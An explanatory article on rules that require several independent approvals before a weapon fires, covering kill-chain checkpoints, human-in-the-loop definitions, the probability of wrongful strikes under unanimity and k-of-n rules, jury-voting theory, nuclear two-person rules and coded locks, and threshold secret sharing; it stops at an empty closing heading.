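# Requiring several independent approvals before a weapon fires

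## What a multiple-approval rule is

A multiple-approval rule allows a weapon to fire only after several people, or several separate systems, have each approved. The best-known example is the pair of keys that two officers must turn to launch a nuclear missile. Armed forces also divide approval for air and drone strikes, and software now provides part of that approval. An *approver* is any person or system whose approval the rule requires. These rules are meant to catch mistakes and to prevent one person from using a weapon on their own initiative. How well they do either depends a good deal on the stage of an attack at which the extra approval is required.

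### One strike from start to finish

Suppose that a surveillance drone films a truck on a country road, and that the truck ends up as the target of a missile. Soldiers call the steps in between a "kill chain" or a "detect-to-engage" sequence. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes its functions in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Boiled down to five steps, and with the places where a rule could ask for a second or third agreement, the sequence looks like this:

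1. Detect. The drone's camera picks up the truck. The rule could insist that a second sensor, say a radar, show something in the same place before anyone goes further.
2. Identify. An analyst concludes that the truck carries a rocket launcher. A second analyst could have to reach the same conclusion, from the same footage or from other evidence.
3. Decide. A commander judges that the truck is a lawful target and that destroying it now is worth the expected harm to people nearby. A legal adviser or a second commander could have to concur.
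4. Authorise. The decision goes out as an order to the crew that controls the missile. Two members of the crew could each have to confirm that the order is genuine.
5. Release. The crew fires. The launcher could need two people at two switches.

A multiple-approval rule could require another approval after a weapon is released, such as while a missile is in flight. Work notes that designers can build checkpoints into an automated sequence, where a human controller reviews the system's status and then stops it, lets it continue or changes the plan.

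The choice of step matters because mistakes are more common at some steps than at others. An analysis of combat in Afghanistan, cited by Work, found that misidentified targets caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible, and that human operators made most of those misidentifications. A second analyst at the identification step might have caught some of these mistakes, which a second person at the firing switch would have done little to prevent.

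### Authenticating, judging and executing

The claim that an attack "takes two people" can mean different things, because a rule may require several people for one of three steps and only one person for the others. Authenticating an order means confirming that it came from someone entitled to give it and that nobody altered it on the way. Judging an attack means deciding whether this target should be hit now with this weapon. Executing an order means carrying it out.

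In a US nuclear launch, the president alone decides whether to give the order, and two officers authenticate and execute it together. The officers follow a *two-person rule*, which prevents anyone from carrying out a critical act alone. The rule guards against a rogue officer but does not provide a second opinion on whether the launch is right.

The Israeli military describes a different division of the work. According to Outlook India (2026), it says that people, not programs, do the analysis that identifies a target, an officer with the proper authority must then approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to attack. Although three sets of people judge each attack, each part of the decision may be checked by only one of them. If the officer accepts the analyst's identification and asks only whether such a target is permitted, and the commander asks only whether the moment is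 right, a wrong identification would get through unless the officer or the commander reopened it.

### How the rules differ

Multiple-approval rules differ most simply in how many approvers must agree. A *unanimity rule* requires all of them. A *k-of-n rule* requires at least k of the n approvers, so under a 2-of-3 rule the weapon may fire on two officers' votes even if the third refuses or cannot be reached. Unanimity is the case where k equals n. A stricter rule makes *wrongful approval* less likely but *wrongful refusal* more likely. Wrongful approval means agreeing to fire at something that should not be attacked. Wrongful refusal means refusing, or failing to answer, when the attack is lawful and the order comes from proper authority.

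Approvers may also answer at the same time or one after another. In a sequence, later approvers usually know what earlier ones decided, and a colonel's signature on the form may influence a major who sees it. A rule can prevent this by making the later check a *blind check*, in which the approver doesn't know what earlier approvers decided.

A multiple-approval rule can give some approvers more power than others. If approval must be unanimous, everyone has a veto. A 2-of-3 rule with equal votes lets any two officers outvote the third, but the rule could instead give one of them, perhaps the legal adviser, a veto that the other two cannot override.

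The word "veto" covers a second arrangement as well, and here the difference is large. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, adapt a scale of five levels of human control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

- A human selects the target and starts the attack.
- A program suggests several targets and a human chooses among them.
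- A program selects the target and a human must approve before the attack.
- A program selects and attacks, while a human supervises and can abort.
- A program does all of it on the basis of goals that people set beforehand.

At the third level a human must approve the attack, so an approver who is distracted, confused or cut off stops it by doing nothing, whereas at the fourth level a human can only abort, and the same inaction lets the attack go ahead. Two supervisors who can each abort an attack therefore give less protection than two approvers who must both agree before the weapon fires, even though either system could truthfully be described as having two people with the power to stop it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept the abort-only arrangement for systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as Israel's Iron Dome against incoming rockets, and would want approval before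 the attack, or stricter human control, nearly everywhere else.

Some approvers are machines. Some weapons, according to Work, search an area and compare what their sensors find with a library of approved targets, and they don't attack unless there is a match. The match is then a condition for firing, just as a person's signature is. One such weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, could fly up to 70 miles and search an area of 62 square miles for missile launchers. In the terms used here, it had at least two approvers, the person who sent it to search and the recognition program, but only the program approved a particular object to attack. The Pentagon tested the system successfully but never fielded it, because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high.

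An approval may cover one target, such as a truck, or a class of targets, such as missile launchers, or a particular group within that class. It may also cover anything that fits a description within a set area and period, such as the next hour. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) treats such limits on target type, place and duration as real forms of control. But it also points out that, even within these limits, the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know which target it will strike, or exactly when and where, because the surroundings trigger it.

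The reason for broad approvals is practical. The CBU-105, an air-dropped bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small submunitions, each of which finds and attacks an armoured vehicle within seconds. Work calculates that putting a person in charge of each one would take 40 operators. A rule of two approvers per target would take 80, each with seconds to answer. The only workable version is to approve the group in advance, which two or three people can do.

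A target group can change after it is approved. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks spotted by scouts 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one, because US policy does not specify how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be. Adding approvers at the start would not settle this, because they would all have approved an attack on the formation before it scattered.

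A weapon can hit something that no one specifically approved, as a reported case from Ukraine illustrates. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Outlook India, Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage believe that operators directed the drone to the station and that onboard software then chose the precise target, apparently propane tanks. Russia has not publicly confirmed this. If the account is right, any number of Russian officers could have approved the strike without any of them approving the precise target.

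### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Public debate about automated weapons mostly uses different terms. Human Rights Watch set out the usual definitions in 2012. A weapon with a human *in the loop* can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A weapon with a human *on the loop* can do both itself, but a person oversees it and can override it. A weapon with a human *out of the loop* can do both without any human input. On the five-level scale, the first three levels are in the loop, the fourth is on the loop and the fifth is out of the loop.

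These labels describe how people and machines share a decision, but not how many people must take part. A strike has a human in the loop whether one tired sergeant approves it with a click, three officers approve it together with little scrutiny while looking at the same screen, or three officers approve it separately, in different buildings and from different intelligence. These arrangements provide very different levels of protection. Definitions that do mention a number specify one person. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by the absence of further intervention by "an operator". Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, quotes a legal definition of the human in the loop as "an individual who is involved in a single, particular decision".

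DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, adds that the labels set no standard for the quality of the human involvement. They cover both a person who understands the evidence and one who presses "fire" every time a light comes on. His example is C-RAM, an American gun system that detects, tracks and shoots down incoming rockets and shells. A human operator certifies the target, but has so little time that some critics regard the system as effectively out of the loop. A second operator with the same display and the same few moments would hardly change that.

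The labels do indicate whether a weapon holds fire when no human responds, which matters to a multiple-approval rule. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's account of an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reporters reviewed. The document describes humans as initiating actions in current practice and envisions systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". The Pentagon says that a human remains in the loop for critical decisions. If the change happened, a rule requiring two approvals would have to become a different kind of rule, because monitors are approvers only if the weapon waits for them.

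### What the extra approver is for

Multiple approval can guard against abuse or error, and each purpose places different requirements on the second approver. To prevent abuse, he mainly has to be outside the first approver's control and willing to refuse an improper order. He doesn't need to know anything about the truck. To prevent error, he has to examine the truck and be capable of getting it right when the first approver gets it wrong. This last condition is *independence*, which means that one approver's error does not make another's more likely. A rule can serve one purpose well and the other badly. For example, the two launch officers can block a rogue colleague but have no part in judging the attack.

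Independence fails completely when a *common cause*, a single fault such as a false report, misleads several approvers at once. If the drone footage carries the wrong location, two careful analysts will agree on the wrong truck. The second analyst still protects against a rogue but adds almost no protection against error.

Approvers can also rely on one another to check a request. The analyst assumes that the commander will look closely, the commander assumes that the analyst already has, and both look less closely than they would alone. Psychologists call this reduced effort on a shared task *social loafing*. Scrutiny can also decline through *habituation*, when an approver handles many requests and grants almost all of them. An officer who has approved two hundred requests and refused one may stop reading them. Both problems are worse than a shared false report in one respect, because someone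 who signs without looking will sign a rogue's request as readily as an honest mistake.

Software can cause a similar problem through *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it or to miss what the machine did not report. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the friendly-fire shootings by US Patriot air-defence units as an example. In the case of the truck, a program might mark the vehicle as a rocket launcher, and the analyst might agree without studying the picture. Or the program might fail to mark a bus just behind the truck, and nobody would look for one. An extra approver who receives only what the software flagged cannot notice the bus.

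## How the number of approvals changes the two kinds of error

Under a unanimity rule, each extra approver makes wrongful approval less likely and wrongful refusal more likely, and simple algebra can be used to calculate by how much. A proposed strike is bad if approving it would be wrongful, and good if refusing it would be wrongful. An approver approves a bad strike with probability $a$ and a good one with probability $c$. A perfect approver would have $a = 0$ and $c = 1$. Real approvers fall short of that but are of some use as long as $c$ is larger than $a$.

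### When everyone must agree

Under a unanimity rule, a proposal gets through only if all $n$ independent approvers approve it. If each approves a bad proposal with probability $a$ and a good one with probability $c$, a bad proposal gets through with probability $a^n$ and a good one with probability $c^n$.

Suppose, for illustration, that $a = 0.10$ and $c = 0.95$. One approver lets through 10% of bad proposals and 95% of good ones. Two approvers let through 1% and 90.25%, and three let through 0.1% and about 85.7%.

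Each extra approver stops 90% of the bad proposals that reach them, but also 5% of the good ones. The first few approvers are worth adding. After three approvals, though, only one bad proposal in a thousand is left for a fourth approver to catch, while 86% of the good ones are left to refuse by mistake. Requiring five approvals would let through about 77% of good strikes, and requiring fourteen would let through fewer than half.

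The probabilities multiply in the same way when the approvers are not equally good. Suppose a careful human accepts 10% of bad proposals and 95% of good ones, while a recognition program accepts 30% of the bad and 90% of the good. Requiring both approvals lets through 3% of the bad proposals and 85.5% of the good ones. Adding the program blocks slightly more good strikes than adding two more careful humans would, and it stops fewer bad ones.

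### When some of them may disagree

A k-of-n rule is more forgiving. If each approver says yes with probability $p$, the chance that at least $k$ of the $n$ say yes is

$$P = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{j} (1-p)^{n-j}$$

where the term in large brackets counts the ways of choosing which $j$ approvers agree. Putting $a$ in place of $p$ gives the rate of wrongful approval, and putting $c$ there gives the rate of rightful approval.

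Under a 2-of-3 rule, exactly two approvers can approve in three ways, each with probability $p^2(1-p)$, and all three approve with probability $p^3$. The total is 0.027 + 0.001, or 2.8%, when $p = a = 0.10$, and about 99.3% when $p = c = 0.95$.

Requiring two of three approvals reduces both errors compared with a single approver, which a unanimity rule can never do. A majority of three pushes any approval rate below one half further down and any rate above one half further up. The 2-of-3 rule therefore does worse than a single approver at stopping decoys that usually fool the approvers. If a well-made decoy gets past each approver 60% of the time, the 2-of-3 rule would let it through about 65% of the time, whereas unanimity among the three would cut the figure to about 22%.

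A larger group can reduce both kinds of error. A 3-of-4 rule lets through 0.37% of bad proposals and 98.6% of good ones, so it beats unanimity between two people on both counts, but four people have to examine every strike. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) treat the best committee size and level of consensus as depending on the balance between the two errors and the cost of each extra evaluation.

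### How many strikes are wrongful

These percentages describe what happens to a given proposal. The share of strikes that are wrongful also depends on what share of proposals are bad. Suppose 200 of 1,000 proposals are bad and 800 are good.

| Rule | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals approved | Wrongful strikes per 1,000 proposals | Rightful strikes per 1,000 proposals | Share of strikes that are wrongful |
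|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 95% | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| Either of two | 19% | 99.75% | 38 | 798 | 4.5% |
| Both of two | 1% | 90.25% | 2 | 722 | 0.28% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 99.3% | 5.6 | 794 | 0.70% |
| All of three | 0.1% | 85.7% | 0.2 | 686 | 0.03% |
| Three of four | 0.37% | 98.6% | 0.7 | 789 | 0.09% |

Under unanimity, the last column follows from the ratio of wrongful to rightful strikes, which equals the ratio of bad to good proposals multiplied by $(a/c)^n$. Here $a/c$ is about 0.105, so each approver divides the ratio by about 9.5.

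The share of strikes that are wrongful depends as much on the initial ratio of good to bad proposals as on the approvers. If nine proposals in ten were bad, perhaps because the analysts were using an out-of-date target list, nearly half of the strikes a single approver allowed would be wrongful. With two approvers as accurate as those in the table, the share would still be about 9%, compared with the table's 0.28%. A low share of wrongful strikes may therefore reflect good proposals more than good approvers.

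The base rate also affects how accurate an approver's refusals look. When approvals come in sequence, the second approver in the example sees the 780 proposals that the first passed, of which only 20 are bad. He refuses 18 of those, along with 38 good ones, so about two thirds of his refusals are mistakes. The third approver refuses about 38 proposals, of which 36 are good. Someone reviewing his refusals would find him wrong 19 times out of 20, even though he is as careful and skilled as the other two.

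Whether to add another approver depends on how much worse it is to hit the wrong thing than to let a proper target go. The second approver prevents 18 wrongful strikes and blocks 38 rightful ones, so adding one is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The third prevents 1.8 and blocks 36, which raises the break-even ratio to about 20, and a fourth raises it to about 190. A commander who thought that killing a family by mistake was 50 times worse than letting a rocket launcher escape should want three approvers and not four, if the only rules available required unanimity. These figures can't be used to determine whether 50 is the right ratio.

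### What to do with a split decision

Economists have studied the same trade-off in firms and bureaucracies. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985; journal version 1986) compares two ways of arranging a pair of evaluators who sometimes misjudge projects. In a hierarchy (the "both of two" row in the table), a lower bureau screens each project and passes the ones it likes to a higher bureau, which must also accept them. In a polyarchy (the "either of two" row), two firms screen separately, and a project that one rejects goes to the other.

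If the evaluators are equally good in both arrangements, the hierarchy, which requires both to approve a project, rejects more bad projects and more good ones than the polyarchy, which requires only one approval. This holds wherever one draws the line between good and bad, because the arrangements differ only when the evaluators disagree, in which case only the polyarchy accepts the project. If each evaluator independently approves a project with probability $p$, the gap between the two acceptance rates is the probability that they disagree, $2p(1-p)$.

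In the strike example, two approvers would disagree on 112 of the 1,000 proposals, 76 of them good and 36 bad. Whether the rule requires both approvals or just one affects only these 112 proposals.

Sah and Stiglitz compare the two arrangements when a good project gains as much as a bad one loses. If half of the projects are good, the polyarchy is better when an evaluator is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one, and the hierarchy is better when the opposite is true. A higher share of good projects favours the polyarchy. With equal stakes, the polyarchy would be better here, since 76 is more than 36. But that assumption suits investment projects much better than missiles, and requiring both approvals is better once a wrongful strike counts for more than about 2.1 wrongful refusals.

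Sah and Stiglitz also compare rules that require acceptance with rules that allow a veto. In theory, requiring two people to approve a strike is the same as letting it go ahead unless one of them objects. They note that this equivalence ignores the work of coordination, since someone who vetoes a project has to tell the others. The two rules also give different results when approvers don't answer. Suppose that each of two officers fails to answer one time in five. If the weapon waits for both approvals, the pair lets through 0.64% of bad strikes and only 58% of good ones. If it fires unless one of them objects, they let through 7.8% of bad strikes, about twelve times as many, and 92% of good ones.

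Sah and Stiglitz then drop the assumption that evaluators apply the same standard in every arrangement, and let them choose how promising a project must look before they accept it. In their model, evaluators in a hierarchy set a lower standard because the lower bureau knows that the higher one will recheck whatever it passes, and the higher bureau knows that the lower one has already checked whatever it receives. In a polyarchy, no one rechecks the projects a firm accepts, and some of the projects it receives are ones another firm has rejected. With these adjusted standards, Sah and Stiglitz can no longer guarantee that the hierarchy rejects more bad projects than the polyarchy.

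It can be sensible for officers to relax their standards when they know another officer must also approve. Suppose two officers do this, so that each approves 20% of bad proposals and 98% of good ones. Together they approve 4% of the bad and 96% of the good. They make fewer errors of both kinds than a single strict officer, but they let through four times as many bad strikes as two strict officers would. A planner who measured officers working alone and then multiplied the results would overestimate how many bad strikes the pair could stop.

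The model also limits what the evaluators can tell each other. The lower bureau sends up only a yes, so the higher bureau can't tell whether it was sure or nearly said no. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if the lower bureau sent its observation instead, at some cost, the higher bureau could judge the project on both observations. For a strike, the equivalent would be an analyst writing "probably a launcher, partly hidden by trees" instead of ticking a box.

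### Approvers who think about when their vote matters

Game theorists have argued that a conscientious approver may vote against his own judgement because the rule demands unanimity. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, make the argument about juries. If a conviction requires every vote, a juror's vote changes the verdict only when all the other jurors vote to convict. So a juror whose own impression is that the defendant is innocent can reason that, if his vote matters, the eleven others think the defendant is guilty, and they are more likely to be right than he is. He therefore votes to convict.

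The same reasoning applies to three officers who must all approve a strike. If one of them thinks a proposal is bad, his refusal changes the outcome only when the other two approve. If each officer voted on his own judgment, about 114 of the 1,000 proposals in the example would get two approvals and one refusal, and about 108 of those would be good. The odds are therefore 20 to 1 that the doubting officer is mistaken. He has a reason to approve unless he thinks a wrongful strike is at least 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

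Twenty was also the break-even figure for adding a third approver, because both calculations concern the same split proposals. An officer is tempted to override his own doubts when the rule is stricter than he thinks it should be. If he puts the ratio at 50, he will vote according to his own judgment under a rule of three, but he may not under a rule of four. With two approvers, the temptation arises only below a ratio of about 2.1, and probably few officers care so little about hitting the wrong people.

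If every officer always approved despite his doubts, approvals would carry no information, and each officer would have good reason to rely on his own evidence again. In the stable outcome, or *Nash equilibrium*, no officer could do better by changing only his own behaviour. Here, that means officers with doubts sometimes approve and sometimes refuse.

The effect is largest when the evidence is poor and the group is big. In a harder case, each approver is right only 70% of the time, half of the proposals are bad, and the approvers regard the two errors as equally serious. If six approvers each voted on their own judgment under a unanimity rule, they would approve fewer than one bad proposal in a thousand but refuse about 88% of good ones. In equilibrium, an approver with doubts still says yes about 65% of the time, and the group approves 18.6% of bad proposals and refuses about 48% of good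 ones. Under a 4-of-6 rule, the same approvers have no reason to override their doubts. They approve about 7% of bad proposals and refuse about 26% of good ones, fewer errors of both kinds than under unanimity in equilibrium.

Three approvers who must all agree would let through about 14% of bad proposals in this case, fewer than the six do. This illustrates Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result that adding jurors can make a unanimous jury more likely to convict an innocent person.

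### Retrials, discussion and experiments

The argument depends on what happens when a group fails to agree. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, a single vote to acquit frees the defendant, but according to Povilonis (2026), juries in serious criminal cases in 49 states must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and otherwise the jury hangs. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, adds the possibility of a mistrial to the model and finds that, under fairly general conditions, jurors can then vote on their own impressions in equilibrium. Unanimity is also the best rule for avoiding errors in this model.

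The reason is that a juror's vote now matters in a second situation, where all the others want to acquit and his vote to convict would hang the jury. So he can no longer assume that everyone else wants to convict whenever his vote matters. If he holds out against eleven votes to convict, the result is a mistrial, not an acquittal.

Most firing rules are closer to the original model than to an American jury, because one refusal stops the strike and sparing the target doesn't require a unanimous vote. Coughlan's first reply therefore helps only where a refused strike can be proposed again, for instance after the drone has made another pass and the analysts have better pictures. That is more likely with a parked launcher than with a moving truck, which may be gone within an hour.

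His second reply is that jurors talk before they vote. If they share what they noticed, each can judge the case on everyone's evidence and has nothing left to infer from the others' votes. Coughlan finds that jurors can then vote sincerely and that unanimity again performs best. This could well apply to three officers in the same operations room, but it can't apply to blind checks.

Discussion works only if people report honestly what they saw, and they may not if they want different things. A legal adviser who considers wrongful strikes 100 times worse than refusals might exaggerate his doubts to a commander who considers them only five times worse. Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013) explain in *Consistency and Communication in Committees* that Coughlan himself proved an impossibility result about honest reporting in the standard model. They show that members with different preferences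 can pool their information truthfully if the model takes into account whether pieces of evidence are consistent with one another. Feddersen had a different doubt about discussion, telling Chen (2002) in *Judging the Jury Vote* that unanimity didn't seem to encourage it as much as some people had thought.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested whether real people reason this way. Volunteers in groups of three or six made a decision like a jury's, each with private evidence pointing one way or the other. The experimenters varied whether conviction needed a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether the group could deliberate before voting. When conviction had to be unanimous, a large fraction of the volunteers voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts.

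Contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction, groups that needed a unanimous vote to convict made fewer wrongful convictions than groups that needed only a majority. The volunteers did override their doubts, but not enough to cancel the protection that unanimity gave.

A later paper, *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, used larger juries and a higher threshold of reasonable doubt, and again found strategic voting, but generally less than the theory predicts. Having jurors vote in turn doesn't automatically remove the problem, since theorists have shown that the same equilibrium can arise when each juror sees the earlier votes. *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* (Li and Suzuki, 2015) found that people still vote strategically when nobody tells them how reliable their evidence is. That finding matters for strikes because no officer knows his own $a$ and $c$.

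These volunteers were not deciding whether to kill anyone, and an officer who would have to answer for a wrongful strike may be much slower to set his doubts aside. With two or three approvers, strategic voting seems to make unanimity less effective than $a^n$ implies, but still worth requiring. The case for a k-of-n rule becomes stronger as the group grows and the evidence gets worse.

### What the calculation assumes

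The formula $a^n$ assumes that approvers are independent. They will often agree because most good proposals look good, which is harmless, but shared mistakes are harmful. If 2% of bad proposals rest on a false report that would deceive anyone, adding approvers who rely on that report cannot bring the rate of wrongful approvals below 2%.

When approvals aren't independent, more agreement can be weaker evidence. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan analyses a Talmudic rule under which the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict. He explains the rule by the possibility that someone powerful controls the court. A controlled court convicts unanimously whether or not the defendant is guilty, so a unanimous vote may show only that the judges weren't free. A single dissent suggests that they were free, which makes the other judges' votes to convict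 more believable.

Dewan's reasoning also applies to three officers with $a = 0.10$ and $c = 0.95$. If they are certainly independent, three approvals are far stronger evidence that the strike is good than two approvals and a refusal. But if the chance that a senior officer told all three to approve exceeds about 17.5%, a unanimous yes is weaker evidence than a two-to-one vote. A military planner would be unlikely to cancel a strike because the vote was unanimous, but might reasonably ask why a group never disagrees.

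The calculation also assumes that $a$ and $c$ stay the same however many other people are checking, but officers may look less closely when someone else is checking too. If this makes each of two officers wrongly approve 32% of bad proposals instead of 10%, the pair will let through slightly more bad strikes than one careful officer would alone.

Finally, every approver has to examine the case. For an officer who only authenticates orders, $a/c$ equals 1, so his approval doesn't change the share of strikes that hit the wrong thing. The same is true of someone who refuses one proposal in five at random, because he cuts both wrongful and rightful strikes by 20%.

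## How keys and codes stop one person from launching

Two missile officers who only authenticate orders can prevent a launch that nobody in authority ordered, but they can't make an ordered launch wiser. Coded locks and split keys also exist to prevent unauthorized launches, and they probably do it well. Almost all of them restrain the people who carry out the order rather than the person who gives it.

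### Who counts as a pair

The American two-person rule covers more than launching. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception.

The U.S. Air Force (2020) accepts someone as a member of a two-person team only if they have passed a reliability screening, trained in nuclear safety and been assigned to the task. They must also know the task's safety requirements and be able to spot a mistake or an unauthorised step promptly. For example, a guard who watches a technician open a warhead doesn't count if he can't tell a correct step from a dangerous one. The reliability screening includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*,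 a chapter of a handbook on the US arsenal.

Other provisions restrict who can form a pair. Two people can't work as a pair if both have only interim certification. Someone who controls the entrance to a "no-lone zone", an area where nobody may be alone, can't form a pair with someone inside it. An unqualified visitor needs two qualified escorts.

Personnel must report a violation whenever a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, whether or not he touched anything. This rule is sensible because good tampering leaves no trace, so the opportunity may be all that anyone can prove afterwards.

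The U.S. Air Force now claims less for the two-person rule than it once did. Its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) gave the aim as ensuring that a lone individual "cannot" perform an incorrect or unauthorised act. The 2020 version gives the aim as to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The newer wording is probably more accurate, because a pair protects a weapon only while both members are paying attention. Airmen at Minot were not paying attention when six nuclear warheads left their base by mistake in 2007.

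### From the message to the key turn

The Minuteman is a nuclear missile that stands in an underground silo, and two officers control it from a buried launch centre some distance away. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the Cold War procedure at Delta One, a launch centre that is now part of a historic site:

1. An alarm sounds, and a coded message over the loudspeaker gives the command to launch.
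2. The two officers verify that the message is authentic.
3. They unlock a small red safe, and each takes a key from it.
4. They strap themselves into their chairs. The commander reads out a series of codes, and the deputy checks and repeats each one.
5. They turn their keys in unison. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person can't turn both.
6. A second "vote" arrives from another launch centre or from an airborne command post, and the missiles launch.

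The whole sequence took less than five minutes on the older Minuteman II, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*.

The current version, the Minuteman III, works in much the same way. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require both officers to authenticate the order before they send either of two commands. The first enables the missile, and the second launches it. One officer quoted in Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* compares enabling the missile to cocking a pistol.

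The rules allow one officer to sleep on duty, but both must be awake when the second person matters most, including when the authentication materials are out of their locked container, when someone may have compromised a code, when most kinds of visitor are present, and when the blast door is unsecured. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* describes two incidents in 2013 in which crews broke this rule by deliberately leaving the door open while one officer slept. The Air Force punished all four officers.

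### Why a second launch centre must agree

The Air Force requires more than two officers' keys to launch a Minuteman missile, because two officers who spend long shifts together underground could conspire, or one could threaten the other. When a crew turns its keys, it sends one vote to the missile, and a launch requires votes from two crews. "One crew can't launch by themselves," an officer told Wiese. A Minuteman squadron has five launch centres, so this is roughly a 2-of-5 rule in which each approver is a pair of officers who must both agree.

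The other centres can also stop a launch. At least two centres must normally be able to monitor each missile and block a launch command, and a crew that sees signs of an unauthorised command must start blocking it at once. The U.S. Air Force also requires a delay of at least 30 minutes on any single launch vote, to give the other crews time to notice it and respond.

The delay suggests that a single vote can eventually take effect if no other centre objects. This would let one surviving crew carry out the president's order after an attack had destroyed the rest. Two votes thus count as approval, while a single vote can be stopped only if a crew at another centre is there to veto it.

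When only one centre can monitor and block a missile, crews must either make the missile safe or follow stricter rules. Under those rules, the remaining centre keeps the code for blocking a launch but loses the codes for starting one, except in advanced states of readiness. In an emergency, commanders can restore its ability to launch, but only if two crews are on duty in the centre and both authenticate the order. This still requires four approvers but puts them in the same room, where an armed intruder or a persuasive colleague could reach them all.

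### Coded locks

Crews also can't launch on their own initiative because they don't hold everything they need. According to the Department of Defense, the crews of land-based missiles, missile submarines and strategic bombers all need a code that someone outside the crew transmits after the president authorises an attack. Without that code, officers couldn't launch however many of them agreed to do so.

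A code can also lock the weapon itself. A *permissive action link* is a device that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. It matters most for a weapon that a thief, a rebel unit or an ally might seize. The Department of Defense says only that such devices delay a deliberate unauthorised detonation. The delay gives guards time to recover the weapon. Some warheads can also disable themselves if someone tampers with them. Not every weapon has all these features.

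Separate devices guard against accidents. Modern US safety requirements call for two independent switches, or "stronglinks", in the part of the warhead that fires it. One opens only for a signal that a person must enter, because the weapon is not allowed to store it. The other opens only when sensors detect the weapon following its expected path, such as a ballistic missile's climb out of the atmosphere and back. The switches act as two approvers that are unusually independent, since a lightning strike is unlikely to produce both signals. The design standard limits the chance of premature detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and to one in a million in a serious accident, such as a plane crash.

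### Two countries, two orders

Allies have divided control in a similar way. Around 1960, launching a Thor missile in Britain took one key from a British officer and another from an American, who controlled the warhead. Neither government could therefore launch one without the other's consent.

NATO still has a version of this arrangement for American bombs that allied aircraft would drop. US troops keep custody of the bombs in peacetime. The Department of Defense lets them hand a bomb to an allied unit only after a valid order arrives through both the American and NATO channels. Even in an emergency, they must keep custody until they receive a valid transfer order.

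In a dual-key arrangement, each government can judge whether an attack is wise. The two governments have different voters and different cities at risk, whereas the two launch officers in a Minuteman centre have the same superiors and the same duty to obey. But an ally's refusal can block only the use of aircraft and crews it controls, so the United States could still use its own missiles.

### Sharing a code among several holders

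Splitting a secret is the simplest way to keep any one person from using it. During some maintenance work, the U.S. Air Force puts two combination locks on a door and forbids anyone to know both combinations. This is a 2-of-2 rule, so the door stays shut if either combination is unavailable.

Threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, lets any k of n holders rebuild a code, while fewer than k learn nothing about it. In a 2-of-3 example, the secret is 7 on a clock with 13 hours, numbered 0 to 12. The person setting up the system picks a random step, say 5, and counts forward from the secret. One step gives 12, which goes to the first holder. Two steps give 17, which is 4 on this clock and goes to the second. Three steps give 22, which is 9 and goes to the third.

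Any two holders can now work backwards. The first and second holders see that one step, from 12 to 4, is 5 hours, so they go back 5 hours from 12 and find 7. The first and third see that two steps, from 12 to 9, are 10 hours, so each step is again 5 hours.

One holder's share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The first holder's share of 12 could come from a secret of 7 and a step of 5, or a secret of 3 and a step of 9. Each of the 13 possible secrets fits exactly one step, so all remain equally likely.

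In general, holder number $x$ receives

$$f(x) = S + r_1 x + r_2 x^2 + \dots + r_{k-1}x^{k-1} \pmod p$$

where $S$ is the secret, the $r$'s are random numbers and $p$ is a prime, 13 in the example and enormous in practice. Any $k$ values of $f$ determine $S$, and $k-1$ values leave it completely open.

Suppose each holder is independently out of reach 10% of the time. If rebuilding the code requires both of two holders, it is possible 81% of the time, but if any two of three will do, it is possible 97.2% of the time. Adding the third holder also creates more pairs who could conspire. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of being willing to misuse the code, the risk that at least two are willing rises from 0.01% to about 0.03%.

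Secret sharing controls who can rebuild a code but doesn't determine whether they should. In the basic scheme, it also protects the code only once, because anyone who sees the rebuilt code can reuse it without the other people who hold shares of it until someone changes the code.

### Always and never

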